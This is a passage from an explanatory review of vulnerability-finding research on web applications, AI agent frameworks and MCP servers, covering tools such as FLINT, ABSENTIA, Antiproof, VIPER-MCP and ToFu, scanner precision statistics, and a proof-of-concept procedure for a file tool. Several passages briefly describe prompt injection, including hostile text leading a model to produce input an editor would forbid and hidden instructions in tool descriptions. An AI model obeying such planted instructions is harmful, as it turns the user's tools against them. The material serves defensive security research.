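A list of checks can mislead a reviewer who notes only that a check exists. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, report 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 popular open-source web applications. They confirmed each with a working exploit on a local copy. In 40 cases the code had no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong object.

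Yang and colleagues set four conditions for a sound check. It must:

- act for the user who is logged in
- concern the object that the request will touch
- end the request if it fails
- be strong enough for the operation (permission to read a file, for example, is not permission to delete it)

In one of their cases, a business-intelligence platform lets any caller delete another user's access token, a credential that lets other programs use the platform. The delete function first calls a permission library and stops if the check fails. But the developer built the description of the token from the caller's own identity instead of looking up the real owner, so the check always passes and the function deletes whichever token is specified in the request. Two neighbouring functions, which list and replace tokens, do limit their searches to the caller's own tokens.

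Researchers have automated this kind of comparison. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) lists several earlier tools, including MACE, which tests whether a program enforces authorization consistently across its database operations. Yang and colleagues' system, FLINT, flags a function if at least two others apply a stronger check to the same type of object. This rule exposed a flaw in a plugin for Mattermost, a team chat program. Users had to own a comment to delete or edit it, but not to restore a deleted one.

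Of the 112 flaws, only that one depended on the comparison. FLINT had already found the others by tracing values through each function. A person can't do that for hundreds of functions, so comparison is probably more useful to human reviewers than it was to FLINT.

### Lusk's audit of nine frameworks

Christopher Lusk made consistency review the main method of a month-long audit, most likely in spring 2026. Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* gives the date as April 2025, which cannot be right because the post discusses flaws in OpenClaw, and Willison (2026) dates that project's first commit to 25 November 2025. The post also mentions a scan of 1,139 MCP servers, which the notes to Lusk's scanner, *WAINGRO*, place in March 2026.

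Lusk looked for each security check in both the API, which receives requests from other programs, and the engine, which carries out the work. The most common problem was that the engine accepted input the interface did not permit. Many frameworks let users build an agent in a visual editor, which may offer only certain components or reject certain web addresses. When Lusk bypassed the editor and sent input straight to the API or engine, those limits often did not apply.

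Web developers have long known not to rely on checks in the browser. Agent frameworks add a new way around these checks, because a model that has read hostile text can produce input that the editor would not allow. An imported file can also contain such input, as in Paperclip.

Lusk filed 18 advisories, and maintainers had accepted and patched six by the time of the post. Server-side request forgery was the most common type, followed by authorization gaps, including blocklists that protected some stored credentials but missed others of the same kind. In the path traversal cases, one route validated a file path but a parallel route did not. Lusk also found test or internal endpoints open to the public, unsafe loading of stored objects, weak cryptography and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of two operations).

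Lusk rates consistency review above fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs) and automated scanning. This is one auditor's impression, and the post doesn't give a count of what each method found. It also omits details of flaws that had not yet been fixed.

#### Variant search

When a project publishes a batch of security fixes, each fix shows a mistake that the developers made at least once. In a variant search, a reviewer reads the change, works out what the new check prevents, and looks for similar code that still lacks it. Two of Lusk's OpenClaw findings came from variant searches.

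There is good evidence that such mistakes cluster. Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 227 functions in the same files as known flaws. They read all 37 functions that FLINT put in its most confident group and found that 24 repeated the known flaw in their file. OpenClaw has a similar pattern on a larger scale. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 advisories and found recurring design faults, including errors in how OpenClaw parses commands before deciding whether to allow them.

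The fix also needs review. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telnetd, a remote-login server with a flaw that let attackers skip the password check. Four weeks after the flaw became public, a second advisory described a way to bypass the patch, which had not filtered the input thoroughly enough.

#### The two clean results

Lusk found nothing to report in CrewAI or in IronClaw, a Rust reimplementation of OpenClaw's architecture. Lusk credits Rust and its type system for IronClaw's result. That may be part of the explanation, but developers using Rust still have to specify who may use a route, and developers who rebuild an existing design can also learn from its published flaws.

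Lusk reviewed nine frameworks in a month, which left only a few days for each, and he describes himself as relatively new to security research. His clean results are worth publishing, but they show only that one person found nothing in a short search.

### Language models as reviewers

The applications in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark have a median of 220 routes, which is a lot for a person to read. Language models can now do much of this work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of the published evidence, that by October 2025 agents could find, validate and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. The share of correct results still varies widely between systems.

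However, a model needs a procedure to follow. Duarte and colleagues gave an agent a whole repository and asked it to look for flaws in up to 200 turns. It used 59 on average, usually stopping because it considered the job finished, and found 3 of the 30 known flaws.

Their system, ABSENTIA, uses the same model and found 19. It first builds a list of the application's routes, then assigns each route to an agent with a fixed task:

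1. State what the route should guarantee, for example that only the owning account can read an invoice.
2. Find the code that enforces this.
3. Describe a request that the route would accept although the guarantee forbids it.

Most of the gain came from reviewing the code route by route, which raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. The fixed task added one more flaw and cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77. Of the 11 flaws ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes missing from its list, and the agents misjudged the other eight. Its reports also need checking, because a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a sample.

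Models can also mistake an ineffective check for a working one. When Yang and colleagues showed a model the token-deletion code, it reported no flaw. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless permission check. FLINT therefore never relies on the model to decide that a function is safe. The model only lists each access to stored data and each check, with the line of code as evidence. A conventional program then traces whether the values in each check come from the user's login, the request or the stored record, and uses the result to decide whether the check counts.

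Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 69 functions, each before and after a published fix. The percentages are averages across projects.

| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code, free to search the repository | 91.9% | 12.3% |

All three used the same underlying model. FLINT was better at finding flaws than the model alone, but Claude Code did better on both measures, at four to five times FLINT's cost. The researchers told Claude Code which function to examine, an advantage that Duarte and colleagues' free-roaming agent lacked. Together, the two studies suggest that a complete list of entry points matters at least as much as the method for judging each one.

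### Antiproof: detectors and demonstrations

Shakevsky and colleagues' system, Antiproof, first uses models to write static detectors, which it reuses across projects. It then uses models to produce a demonstration specific to each suspected flaw.

To make a detector, models analyze public reports and fixes for one type of flaw, write a search for it, and refine the search until it finds every known case and raises few false alarms. The current 32 detectors cover 45 types of flaw.

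The detectors use a looser test than taint analysis. Let R_E be the set of functions that an attacker's request can reach, and R_S the set of functions from which the program can reach a particular sink. The sink becomes a candidate if the two sets overlap:

R_S ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

This ignores whether the attacker's data reaches the sink, so it produces many more candidates but misses fewer flaws. When Shakevsky and colleagues used ordinary data-flow analysis instead, the number of candidates on their benchmarks fell from 32,705 to 2,028, and known flaws detected fell from 64 to 46.

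A detector can also link pieces of code that share a resource and compare them, much as a person would in a consistency review. In Git, the version-control program, the code that wrote a settings file and the code that read it handled a special character differently, which created a vulnerability. The detector links those two pieces of code through the file.

For each candidate, a model then tries to write two demonstrations. A "proof of vulnerability" triggers the flaw in isolation. A "proof of exploitability" must give an attacker some benefit on a realistic installation, and a small program, called the oracle, checks whether it succeeds. To test for file access, the oracle hides a random secret in a file and accepts the proof only if it returns that secret, so a convincing report is not enough to pass. A failed attempt does not show that the code is safe, because the model may have missed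 an attack that works.

Antiproof detected 64 of 66 known vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for the best coding agents, 17 for Semgrep and 6 for CodeQL. The comparison probably overstates Antiproof's advantage, because its makers tuned the detectors on known flaws and studied more than 400 earlier reports from the projects they evaluated.

A harder test, a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects, cost $2,828 and produced 17,574 candidates, 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and 510 proofs of exploitability. The researchers had time to review and begin disclosing only 100 of the findings, and had received 12 CVE identifiers when they published. The confirmed flaws include some that let attackers run code remotely in vLLM and LiteLLM, two programs that many companies use to serve or connect to language models.

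Antiproof is less suited to checking permissions between users. Its authentication oracle places a guard in front of protected routes and detects requests that get through without a login. In the invoice example the attacker has a valid login, and none of the oracles that Shakevsky and colleagues describe tests whether one user can read another's records. They acknowledge that such cases may need new oracles, which experts would have to write and review. The Paperclip import flaw would be easier to confirm, because it ends with a command running on the server. In Grafana, a monitoring program, Antiproof raised two candidate flaws and proved neither. FLINT later found an exploitable access-control flaw there, although the two systems may have examined different versions.

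## How often scanner alerts are right

Rules and reviewing models both raise false alerts. Checking alerts is a reasonable use of an auditor's time if half of them are real, but if only one in twenty-five is, most of the work goes into false alarms.

### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

To measure a scanner, researchers run it on software whose flaws they already know and count four outcomes:

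- true positives (TP): flaws that the scanner flags
- false negatives (FN): flaws that it misses
- false positives (FP): sound items that it flags
- true negatives (TN): sound items that it leaves alone

These counts give three rates:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of alerts that point to real flaws, and recall is the share of real flaws that the scanner flags. The false positive rate is the share of items without flaws that the scanner flags. Most of a scanner's alerts can be wrong even if its false positive rate is only 5%, because that is 5% of all the items without flaws, which may far outnumber the items with flaws.

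Precision therefore depends on how common flaws are. If p is the share of servers that are vulnerable, then:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Suppose a scanner flags 90% of vulnerable servers and 5% of sound ones. On 10,000 servers it would give these results:

| Vulnerable servers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
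| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. Flaws are far more common in many test collections, including Agent Audit's benchmark, than in ordinary code, so a developer should expect lower precision than the published figure.

### A comparison on 260 servers

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on 130 MCP servers with known flaws and 130 without. All the flaws were of the kind that taint analysis looks for, such as command injection and path traversal. Two security experts had checked each server in the second group and found no exploitable flaws of this kind.

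VIPER-MCP, the researchers' own system, finds suspicious data flows in the code and then tries to exploit them through an agent. Cisco's MCP Scanner uses a language model to judge a server from its tool descriptions and other metadata. MCPSafetyScanner uses AI agents to probe a running server.

| Tool | Sound servers flagged | Vulnerable servers flagged | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
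| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 | 47 of 130 | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Cisco's scanner | 32 of 130 | 35 of 130 | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 120 of 130 | 0% | 92.3% |

Cisco's scanner flagged almost as many sound servers as vulnerable ones, and the difference of three servers could easily be chance. If 50 of 1,000 servers (5%) were vulnerable, the scanner would flag about 13 of those 50 and 234 of the 950 sound ones. About 5% of its flags would be right, so a developer would do nearly as well by picking servers at random. MCPSafetyScanner did worse, because it flagged more sound servers than vulnerable ones.

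Sun and colleagues explain that Cisco's scanner reads tool descriptions, so it flags legitimate but powerful tools as unsafe and can't trace a value through the code. MCPSafetyScanner often flags ordinary file access as a sign of compromise, and its probes frequently fail to reach the vulnerable code. The comparison is a little unfair to Cisco because its scanner also checks for odd descriptions and policy violations, so some of its 32 false alarms may have concerned real problems of another kind.

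But the scanner also did badly on a task closer to its purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test in which attackers had tampered with MCP servers. Cisco's scanner, running offline with its built-in pattern rules, had a recall of 15.9% and a false positive rate of 16.3%. It missed malicious instructions in unfamiliar wording and code changes that didn't alter the tool list. In the same test, a program that monitors agents as they run flagged every session, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%.

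#### Zero false alarms in 130 servers

VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms, but 130 servers are too few to show that it never does. If its true false positive rate were 2%, the chance of seeing none in 130 would be:

0.98¹³⁰ ≈ 0.07

An error rate of 2% remains plausible, since a test of this size would still have a 7% chance of finding no errors. When a test of n items finds no errors, a common rule of thumb sets the upper limit on the error rate at 3/n, which is 2.3% here.

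A false-positive rate of 2% would matter in a large scan. With VIPER-MCP's recall, about 71% of its reports would be right if 5% of servers were vulnerable, but only about 32% if 1% were. The system probably does better than this, because it confirms a flaw only after an attack has had a visible effect, which rarely happens by accident. This is inferred from how the system works, and the results from the 130 servers aren't enough on their own to establish it.

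#### Recall on a tool's own discoveries

VIPER-MCP's recall of 92.3% is inflated for a different reason. Of the 130 vulnerable servers in the test, 67 were included because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws in an earlier scan, so they mostly test whether it can find the same flaws again.

The other 63 had flaws from public records. Sun and colleagues attribute all ten of VIPER-MCP's misses to types of flaw it does not cover, such as SQL injection, in which outside text becomes part of a database command. VIPER-MCP can't have discovered flaws of those types itself, so all ten misses must be among the 63. It therefore detected 53 of the 63, a recall of 84%.

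This is still a strong result, far above the other tools' overall recall, but it applies only to servers that VIPER-MCP can handle. The researchers started with 146 published flaws and removed those in other kinds of software or in unsupported programming languages. They also had to get each remaining server running.

*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) gives a similar comparison for scanners that read code, using 32 published flaws in MCP servers. CodeQL found 1, Semgrep 8, Snyk Code 10, and MCPScan, a scanner made for MCP servers, 11. The paper's own tool, MCP-BiFlow, found 30. CodeQL's default queries did not treat the arguments of MCP tools as untrusted, so for most of these flaws it had no untrusted input to trace. The test includes no sound servers, so it can't measure precision, the share of a tool's alerts that are right.

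### Alerts across thousands of servers

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, July 2026) describes MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers, more than half of which the researchers managed to run. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also often gave inconsistent results.

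A warning that applies to 97 of every 100 servers can't help anyone choose between them. If 5% of the servers were vulnerable, the scanners would also have to be flagging about 97% of the servers that weren't.

The hand check also doesn't show what share of servers have a real problem, because it measured alerts, and one server can have many. A server with ten alerts, nine of them false, still has a problem. Halving the 96.89% to get about 48% of servers would therefore be a mistake. Calculating the real share would require the number of true alerts on each server.

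#### Precision by type of flaw

A single precision figure can hide large differences between rules. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry with 31 text patterns, then checked 294 alerts by hand, 42 for each of seven types of problem. Overall, 56% of the checked alerts were real.

| Type of problem | Precision | Servers flagged | Servers after correction |
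|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Network access without a login | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Command injection | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |

A text pattern can detect that a developer has not fixed the version of a dependency (an outside component). It does badly on command injection because that requires tracing where the text in a command came from. Kraishan recommends running data-flow analysis on command-injection alerts before a person reviews them.

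The last column is the share of servers flagged multiplied by the precision. This correction lowers the share of servers with a high-severity problem from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. The individual figures are uncertain because one person did all the checking and the samples were small. For command injection, 7 of 42 alerts were real, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 31% for the precision.

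The correction removes false alarms but does not account for flaws the scanner missed. To look for those, Kraishan had 120 files without alerts checked, and two contained a real problem. Kraishan calls this miss rate small, but at that rate about 4,000 of the more than 244,000 files without alerts would contain a problem, nearly as many as the scanner's 4,719 true and false alerts combined. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, but they are a reason to treat 7.6% as a minimum.

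The scanner also found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions to the model in 14,353 servers. Obvious cases are therefore rare, if they exist at all, but well-disguised ones could be more common because a text pattern would miss them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 deliberately malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected only four of them.

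### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

Two researchers at the security company Trend Micro used language models to search for flaws in more than 19,000 repositories of MCP server code. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, give the number of alerts at each stage:

| Stage | Alerts |
|---|---|
| First pass by a Gemini model | 17,558 |
| Second pass by the same model, with instructions to be critical | just over 15,000 |
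| Random sample from the second pass | 2,287 |
| Alerts in the sample that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept | 438 |
| Alerts that people confirmed | 93 |

The second pass removed only about one alert in seven. A different model then rejected four-fifths of the sample, and people rejected four-fifths of the rest, leaving 4.1% of the sampled alerts as confirmed flaws. Oliveira and Fiser call this figure a "true-positive rate", which usually means recall, but it is precision. Stronger models have since come out, so a new sweep might well do better.

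#### Why people rejected the alerts

Of the 438 alerts, 56.4% did not account for the context of the code. For example, the model flagged an SQL injection that would let a caller change a database, although the server already allowed callers to change it. In other cases, an attacker would have needed direct access to a server on the user's own machine to exploit the flaw, and that access would have been a more serious problem than the flaw.

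Another 17% were alerts that a server had no login. Oliveira and Fiser did not count a missing login as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers don't have one, and they had told the model to ignore the issue. About 5% were real flaws that an attacker was very unlikely to exploit.

Some of these rejections depend on assumptions about the attacker. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied servers on users' own machines and assumed that the attacker reaches them only through indirect prompt injection. Under that assumption, a flaw in a local server can be serious.

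Oliveira and Fiser acknowledge that some of the flaws they rejected might be exploitable. They note that 17% of the alerts they rejected for lack of context, or about 42 alerts, involved running code remotely. If all of them counted as real, the number of confirmed flaws would rise from 93 to 135, and the precision of the last model's alerts from 21% to 31%.

*Unsafe by Flow* reports a similar proportion for MCP-BiFlow, which relies mainly on taint analysis. Reviewers examined 549 groups of alerts and confirmed 118 flaws (21%). They rejected 216 groups in the first round, most often because the user's input did not control the address that the server contacted. The researchers caution that the 21% figure is not a direct measure of precision, because they set the tool to report generously and then applied strict standards for disclosure.

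#### The estimate of 770

Oliveira and Fiser estimate that the 19,000 repositories contain about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities. They reach this number by multiplying the 4.1% by 19,000. But 4.1% is a rate per alert, and 19,000 is a number of repositories. The sample came from about 15,000 alerts, so the calculation should be:

15,000 × 93 / 2,287 ≈ 610 vulnerabilities

The number of vulnerable repositories would be smaller than the number of flaws, because one repository can have several. The 93 confirmed flaws were in 68 repositories, or about 1.4 in each. Dividing 610 flaws by that average gives roughly 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The number with these flaws is probably lower still, because a sample of about one alert in seven will often include only one of a repository's several flaws, which makes the average too low.

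The estimate could also be too low, because nobody checked the 1,849 sampled alerts that Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded. If 5% of those were real, they would add 92 flaws to the 93 and double the estimate. Oliveira and Fiser allow for this by assuming that the model kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws, which is the main reason their range extends to 1,650. They had no measurement to support that assumption, but could have obtained one by reading a random 200 of the discarded alerts.

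The figure of 770 is therefore plausible as a rough number of vulnerabilities, though the calculation behind it is wrong. The article's summary also presents the range of 600 to 1,650 as the number of vulnerable repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6% of the total, but the sample supports that claim much more weakly.

### Scanners that disagree about agent skills

Two good scanners looking for the same thing should mostly flag the same items. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, offers a large test of this because it runs several scanners on each skill. These scanners mainly look for malicious code and excessive powers, so their results don't show how well scanners find accidental flaws.

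Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills:

- VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus programs. It flagged 7.8% of the skills.
- A static scanner searches for dangerous patterns, such as exposed keys. It flagged 6.6%.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge a skill's instructions and the powers it asks for. It flagged 48.7%.

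All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases. Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. For any pair of scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

That last figure overstates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as the static scanner, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything the static scanner did. It actually flagged 79% of the static scanner's flagged skills, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two agree more often than chance would predict. VirusTotal and the static scanner are a better comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586.

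Koc and colleagues, several of whom work for the OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. Of the 206 skills the registry had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. This fits their explanation, since antivirus programs look for known malware in files. But the registry's verdicts came almost entirely from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they don't show which scanner was right.

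*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then resolved their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader criterion than being malicious.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
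| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged, so a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

The precision figures are as high as they are partly because problems were common in the test. The published rates imply that about 39% of the skills should have been flagged. If only 5% should have been, the language-model scanner's precision would fall from 67% to about 15%. The 180 skills also may not be typical of the registry, because they came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March.

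Scanners also disagree about software other than agents. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) compares three scanners on container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Of the distinct findings, 66.8% appeared in only one scanner's results and 2.7% appeared in all three. These scanners search for published vulnerabilities in known packages, which should be easier than judging new code.

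### What a count of vulnerable servers can show

Published figures for MCP servers range from nearly all of them to fewer than one in 300:

| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Servers that scanners rated as risky | 96.89% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Servers with at least one weakness that scanners flagged | 86% |
| Kraishan | Servers with a high-severity match for a text pattern | 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correction |
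| *Unsafe by Flow* | Servers with a flaw that reviewers confirmed | 0.6% (87 of 15,452) |
| Sun and colleagues | Repositories with a flaw that the researchers exploited | At most 0.3% (106 flaws in 39,884) |

Stricter standards of proof only partly explain why the share falls. Ananto and colleagues confirmed bugs in 43% of servers, partly because they used a broad definition of a bug. Sun and colleagues looked for three types of flaw and required a working attack through an agent. The studies also drew their servers from different places.

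A count of confirmed flaws gives the minimum number of flaws in the scanned code. Sun and colleagues showed that the repositories they scanned had at least 106 previously unknown flaws. The repositories may have others, since the system can't find some kinds of flaw, such as SQL injection and missing logins. A count of alerts doesn't give a minimum unless someone has measured how many of them are real.

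Huang and colleagues point out that a mistake in one shared function can affect several tools but produce only one alert. They catalogued 21,097 servers and confirmed 150 flaws, but dividing one number by the other wouldn't give the rate of flaws, because they tested only selected candidates from the servers they could run. They also found that 16.4% of 4,806 servers can use files although their main purpose is something else. Many of those servers have a good reason, such as saving their own data, so this isn't the share of servers that are vulnerable.

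Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

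## Testing a tool directly

The simplest way to check an alert about a program is to run the program. In a direct test, the tester calls the suspect tool from a small client program and chooses the arguments by hand. Leaving out the language model removes a source of variation, since a model might refuse the request or reword the arguments. The test does not show whether an outsider could get those arguments to the tool.

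### A proof of concept for a file tool

The hypothetical MCP server described earlier has a file tool that reads notes. The tool should read from only one folder, which its description calls a workspace. A reviewer suspects that some file names get past the check, and can test this with a proof of concept in six steps.

1. Pin the version. The tester records the exact version of the server and of the packages it depends on. Otherwise an update could add or remove the flaw between two runs, and the maintainers might end up testing different code.
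2. Isolate the server. It runs in a disposable virtual machine or container that holds no real documents, passwords or API keys.
3. Plant a marker. The tester puts an ordinary note in the workspace and a second file in a neighbouring folder. The second file contains a long random string, which is very unlikely to turn up in a reply by chance. The account that runs the server must have permission to read this file, or the operating system will block the read and the tool will look safer than it is.
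4. Send one input. The tester calls the tool once, with a file name that leads to the marker file.
5. Observe the effect. The tester keeps the tool's reply and a log of the files that the server opened.
6. Run a control. The tester resets the environment and makes the same call with the name of the ordinary note, which the tool should return.

The control matters because a broken server doesn't leak anything either. These are the main possible results:

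| Control | Reply to the suspect name | Marker file | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Contains the random string | Opened | The tool broke its rule |
| Works | Error | Opened | The tool broke its rule, but the caller didn't get the contents |
| Works | Error | Not opened | The tool stopped this input, though others may get through |
| Fails | Error | Not opened | The test shows nothing |

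The two calls differ only in the file name, so any difference in the result must come from the name. Once the maintainers have a fix, they can run the same test on the new version and should get the result in the third row.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that plants different markers in files, in the server's environment variables (where many programs keep their API keys) and in the arguments of each call, then searches the tool's replies for them. In 12 of the 33 repositories it tested this way, at least one marker reached text that a model would read.

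The meaning of such a result depends on where the marker came from. One server returned a marker from its environment variables, so it could have returned a real key the same way. Another couldn't find the item the scanner asked for and repeated the scanner's own argument in the error message. Tan and colleagues don't count the second case as a vulnerability, because the caller learned nothing new.

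### Isolating the test machine

Ananto and colleagues saw four servers affect the test machine during their experiments with ToFu, their automated tester. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another followed a path out of the notes folder it was supposed to stay in. A third closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened, and the fourth started new processes without limit.

As far as the account shows, nobody designed these servers to be malicious. An automated tester sends thousands of strange inputs to tools that can delete files and run commands, so some damage is likely even without malicious intent.

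ToFu runs inside Bubblewrap, a Linux program that restricts what other programs can see and change. The server gets a read-only view of the disk and its own temporary folder. This would stop a tool from deleting the tester's files, but containing a runaway server also requires a limit on its processes. Testing a tool that sends email or changes an online account requires blocking the network connection or using a dummy account.

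Tan and colleagues run servers under the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) where they can. This stricter environment lets a program use only the folders and environment variables that the tester has granted, and their setup blocks network connections by default. Most existing MCP servers aren't built for WASI, so the scanner starts those as ordinary programs, and the researchers recommend adding a separate sandbox.

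Their scanner also skips any tool whose name or description suggests deleting, writing, installing or running something. This makes the test safer but leaves out many of the tools where a flaw would do the most harm. A tester with a properly isolated machine can include them.

### Why a crash is a poor oracle

Fuzzing programs traditionally look for crashes, which are easy to detect without knowing what the software is for. This works well for memory errors, but few of the flaws in agent tools cause a crash. For example, when the note-reading tool opens a file outside the workspace, it returns the contents and reports success.

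ToFu's checks include one for crashes. In one full run on 273 servers, that check fired on only one tool, and none of the run's 436 candidate bugs depended on it.

A better oracle must be based on what the tool should refuse. The schema seldom specifies this, so Ananto and colleagues take their security rules from the English description that the developer wrote for the model.

### How ToFu turns a description into a test

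One of the researchers' examples is a tool that takes a screenshot of a web page. It has twelve arguments, including a required one for the page's address.

ToFu first reads the tool's metadata (its name, description and schema). The screenshot tool's schema specifies a text input, and the server checks only that the text is formatted as an address. Such an address can point to a website or to a file on the server's disk. Only the word "webpage" in the description rules out local files.

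Next, ToFu chooses from a collection of 74 checks, most of them based on weaknesses in the CWE catalogue. (The paper calls them "sanitizers", but they detect unsafe behaviour and don't clean data.) Each check specifies:

- the kind of argument it applies to
- hostile inputs to try
- the rule that the tool should follow
- the evidence that would show a violation

GPT-4.1, a language model, reads the metadata and selects the relevant checks. It picks three per tool on average, but picked eight for the address in the screenshot tool. Of the 74 checks, 27 run only if the model selects them, 11 run on every call, 35 run whenever the relevant evidence appears, and one is never used.

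The model also writes down how the tool should respond to a bad input. Some tools must raise an error, some may return something harmless such as an empty list, and others should accept the input as normal. ToFu doesn't treat code as hostile when a tool's purpose is to run code, which is one reason its results differ from VIPER-MCP's for some servers.

ToFu then has the model adapt examples from a prepared collection to fit the tool's schema, giving about 11 starting inputs per tool. Atheris, a fuzzing program from Google, varies these for 60 seconds and builds on the inputs that reach new parts of the code. The median speed is about 43 calls per second, or roughly 2,600 per minute.

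While a Python tool runs, 21 tracers record sensitive operations such as opening a file, starting a program or connecting to a network address. For a file, ToFu follows any links to find its true location and compares that with the permitted folder. The tester has to supply that folder in the settings, because a description that mentions "the workspace" rarely gives its location.

The last stage is the verdict. If a tracer records a forbidden operation, that is a violation in itself. ToFu can't trace JavaScript servers, which run as separate processes, so for these it relies mainly on a simpler test:

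violation = the input breaks the rule **and** the tool does not reject it

The screenshot server is written in JavaScript. ToFu gave it the address of a local file, and the tool returned an image with a message that the screenshot had succeeded. The rule the model had written required the tool to raise an error in this case, so ToFu reported a violation. The researchers repeated the call by hand and found that the tool would display any file the server's account could read.

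The model doesn't judge the test results, so it can't misread one as a finding. But if it earlier chose a wrong rule for what the tool should reject, the verdict will be wrong. Accepting a bad input is also weaker evidence than a recorded operation, since the tool might do nothing harmful with the input. Of the 508 candidates that ToFu reported in the main study, 326 came with a recorded operation or with hostile text in the output. The other 182 were based only on the tool accepting the input.

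### What ToFu found

Ananto and colleagues reproduced the 508 candidates from their 273 servers and read the code to work out what each server was for. They rejected 103 candidates as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates, leaving 253 confirmed bugs. Including duplicates, about 80% of the candidates were real.

| Type of bug | Confirmed | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns markup from its input without making it harmless |
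| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Copies line breaks into a log, so a caller can forge entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs part of its input as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Leaves a file behind after the call |

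The top three types make up 94% of the total, and two of them are often minor. Reflected output is most dangerous when a browser displays the result, because the browser may run the markup as code. The researchers rate log injection as low-impact when the log is only debugging output.

Path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection together account for 79 bugs, or 31%. These are closer to what most people mean by a vulnerability. So although the study found a verified bug in 43% of servers, an attacker couldn't necessarily read files or run commands on all of them.

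The counts also depend on which checks the collection contains. The researchers added the check for reflected output during development, after a run revealed bugs that no existing check covered, and it later produced the largest category.

### How much the results vary

Ananto and colleagues ran the full system three times on the same servers to see how repeatable the results were. They reused the model's answers, so only the fuzzer's random choices changed. The runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates before any human review.

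The three runs produced similar totals, about 430 candidates each, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three. The Jaccard overlap between each pair of runs, which is the number of candidates found in both divided by the number found in either, ranged from 0.75 to 0.81. Each run in a pair therefore found roughly 45 to 60 candidates that the other missed.

A single clean fuzzing run is weak evidence that a tool is safe. To confirm a fix, a developer should replay the exact input that triggered the bug, because another fuzzing run could miss the bug by luck.

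Longer tests find a few more bugs. The researchers tested 34 servers for 24 hours each, which added 22 of the 253 confirmed bugs, the slowest of which took 70 minutes to appear. About 80% of the reproducible bugs on those servers appeared within the first minute. If the other servers are similar, the one-minute tests missed perhaps a fifth of the bugs a longer run would have found.

#### Switching on every check

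The researchers also tried running all 74 checks on every tool, since the model might overlook a relevant one. The number of reports more than doubled, and among the tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. A rule for web addresses, for example, makes little sense for a tool that expects a file name, and a tool that accepts input the rule forbids may be working correctly.

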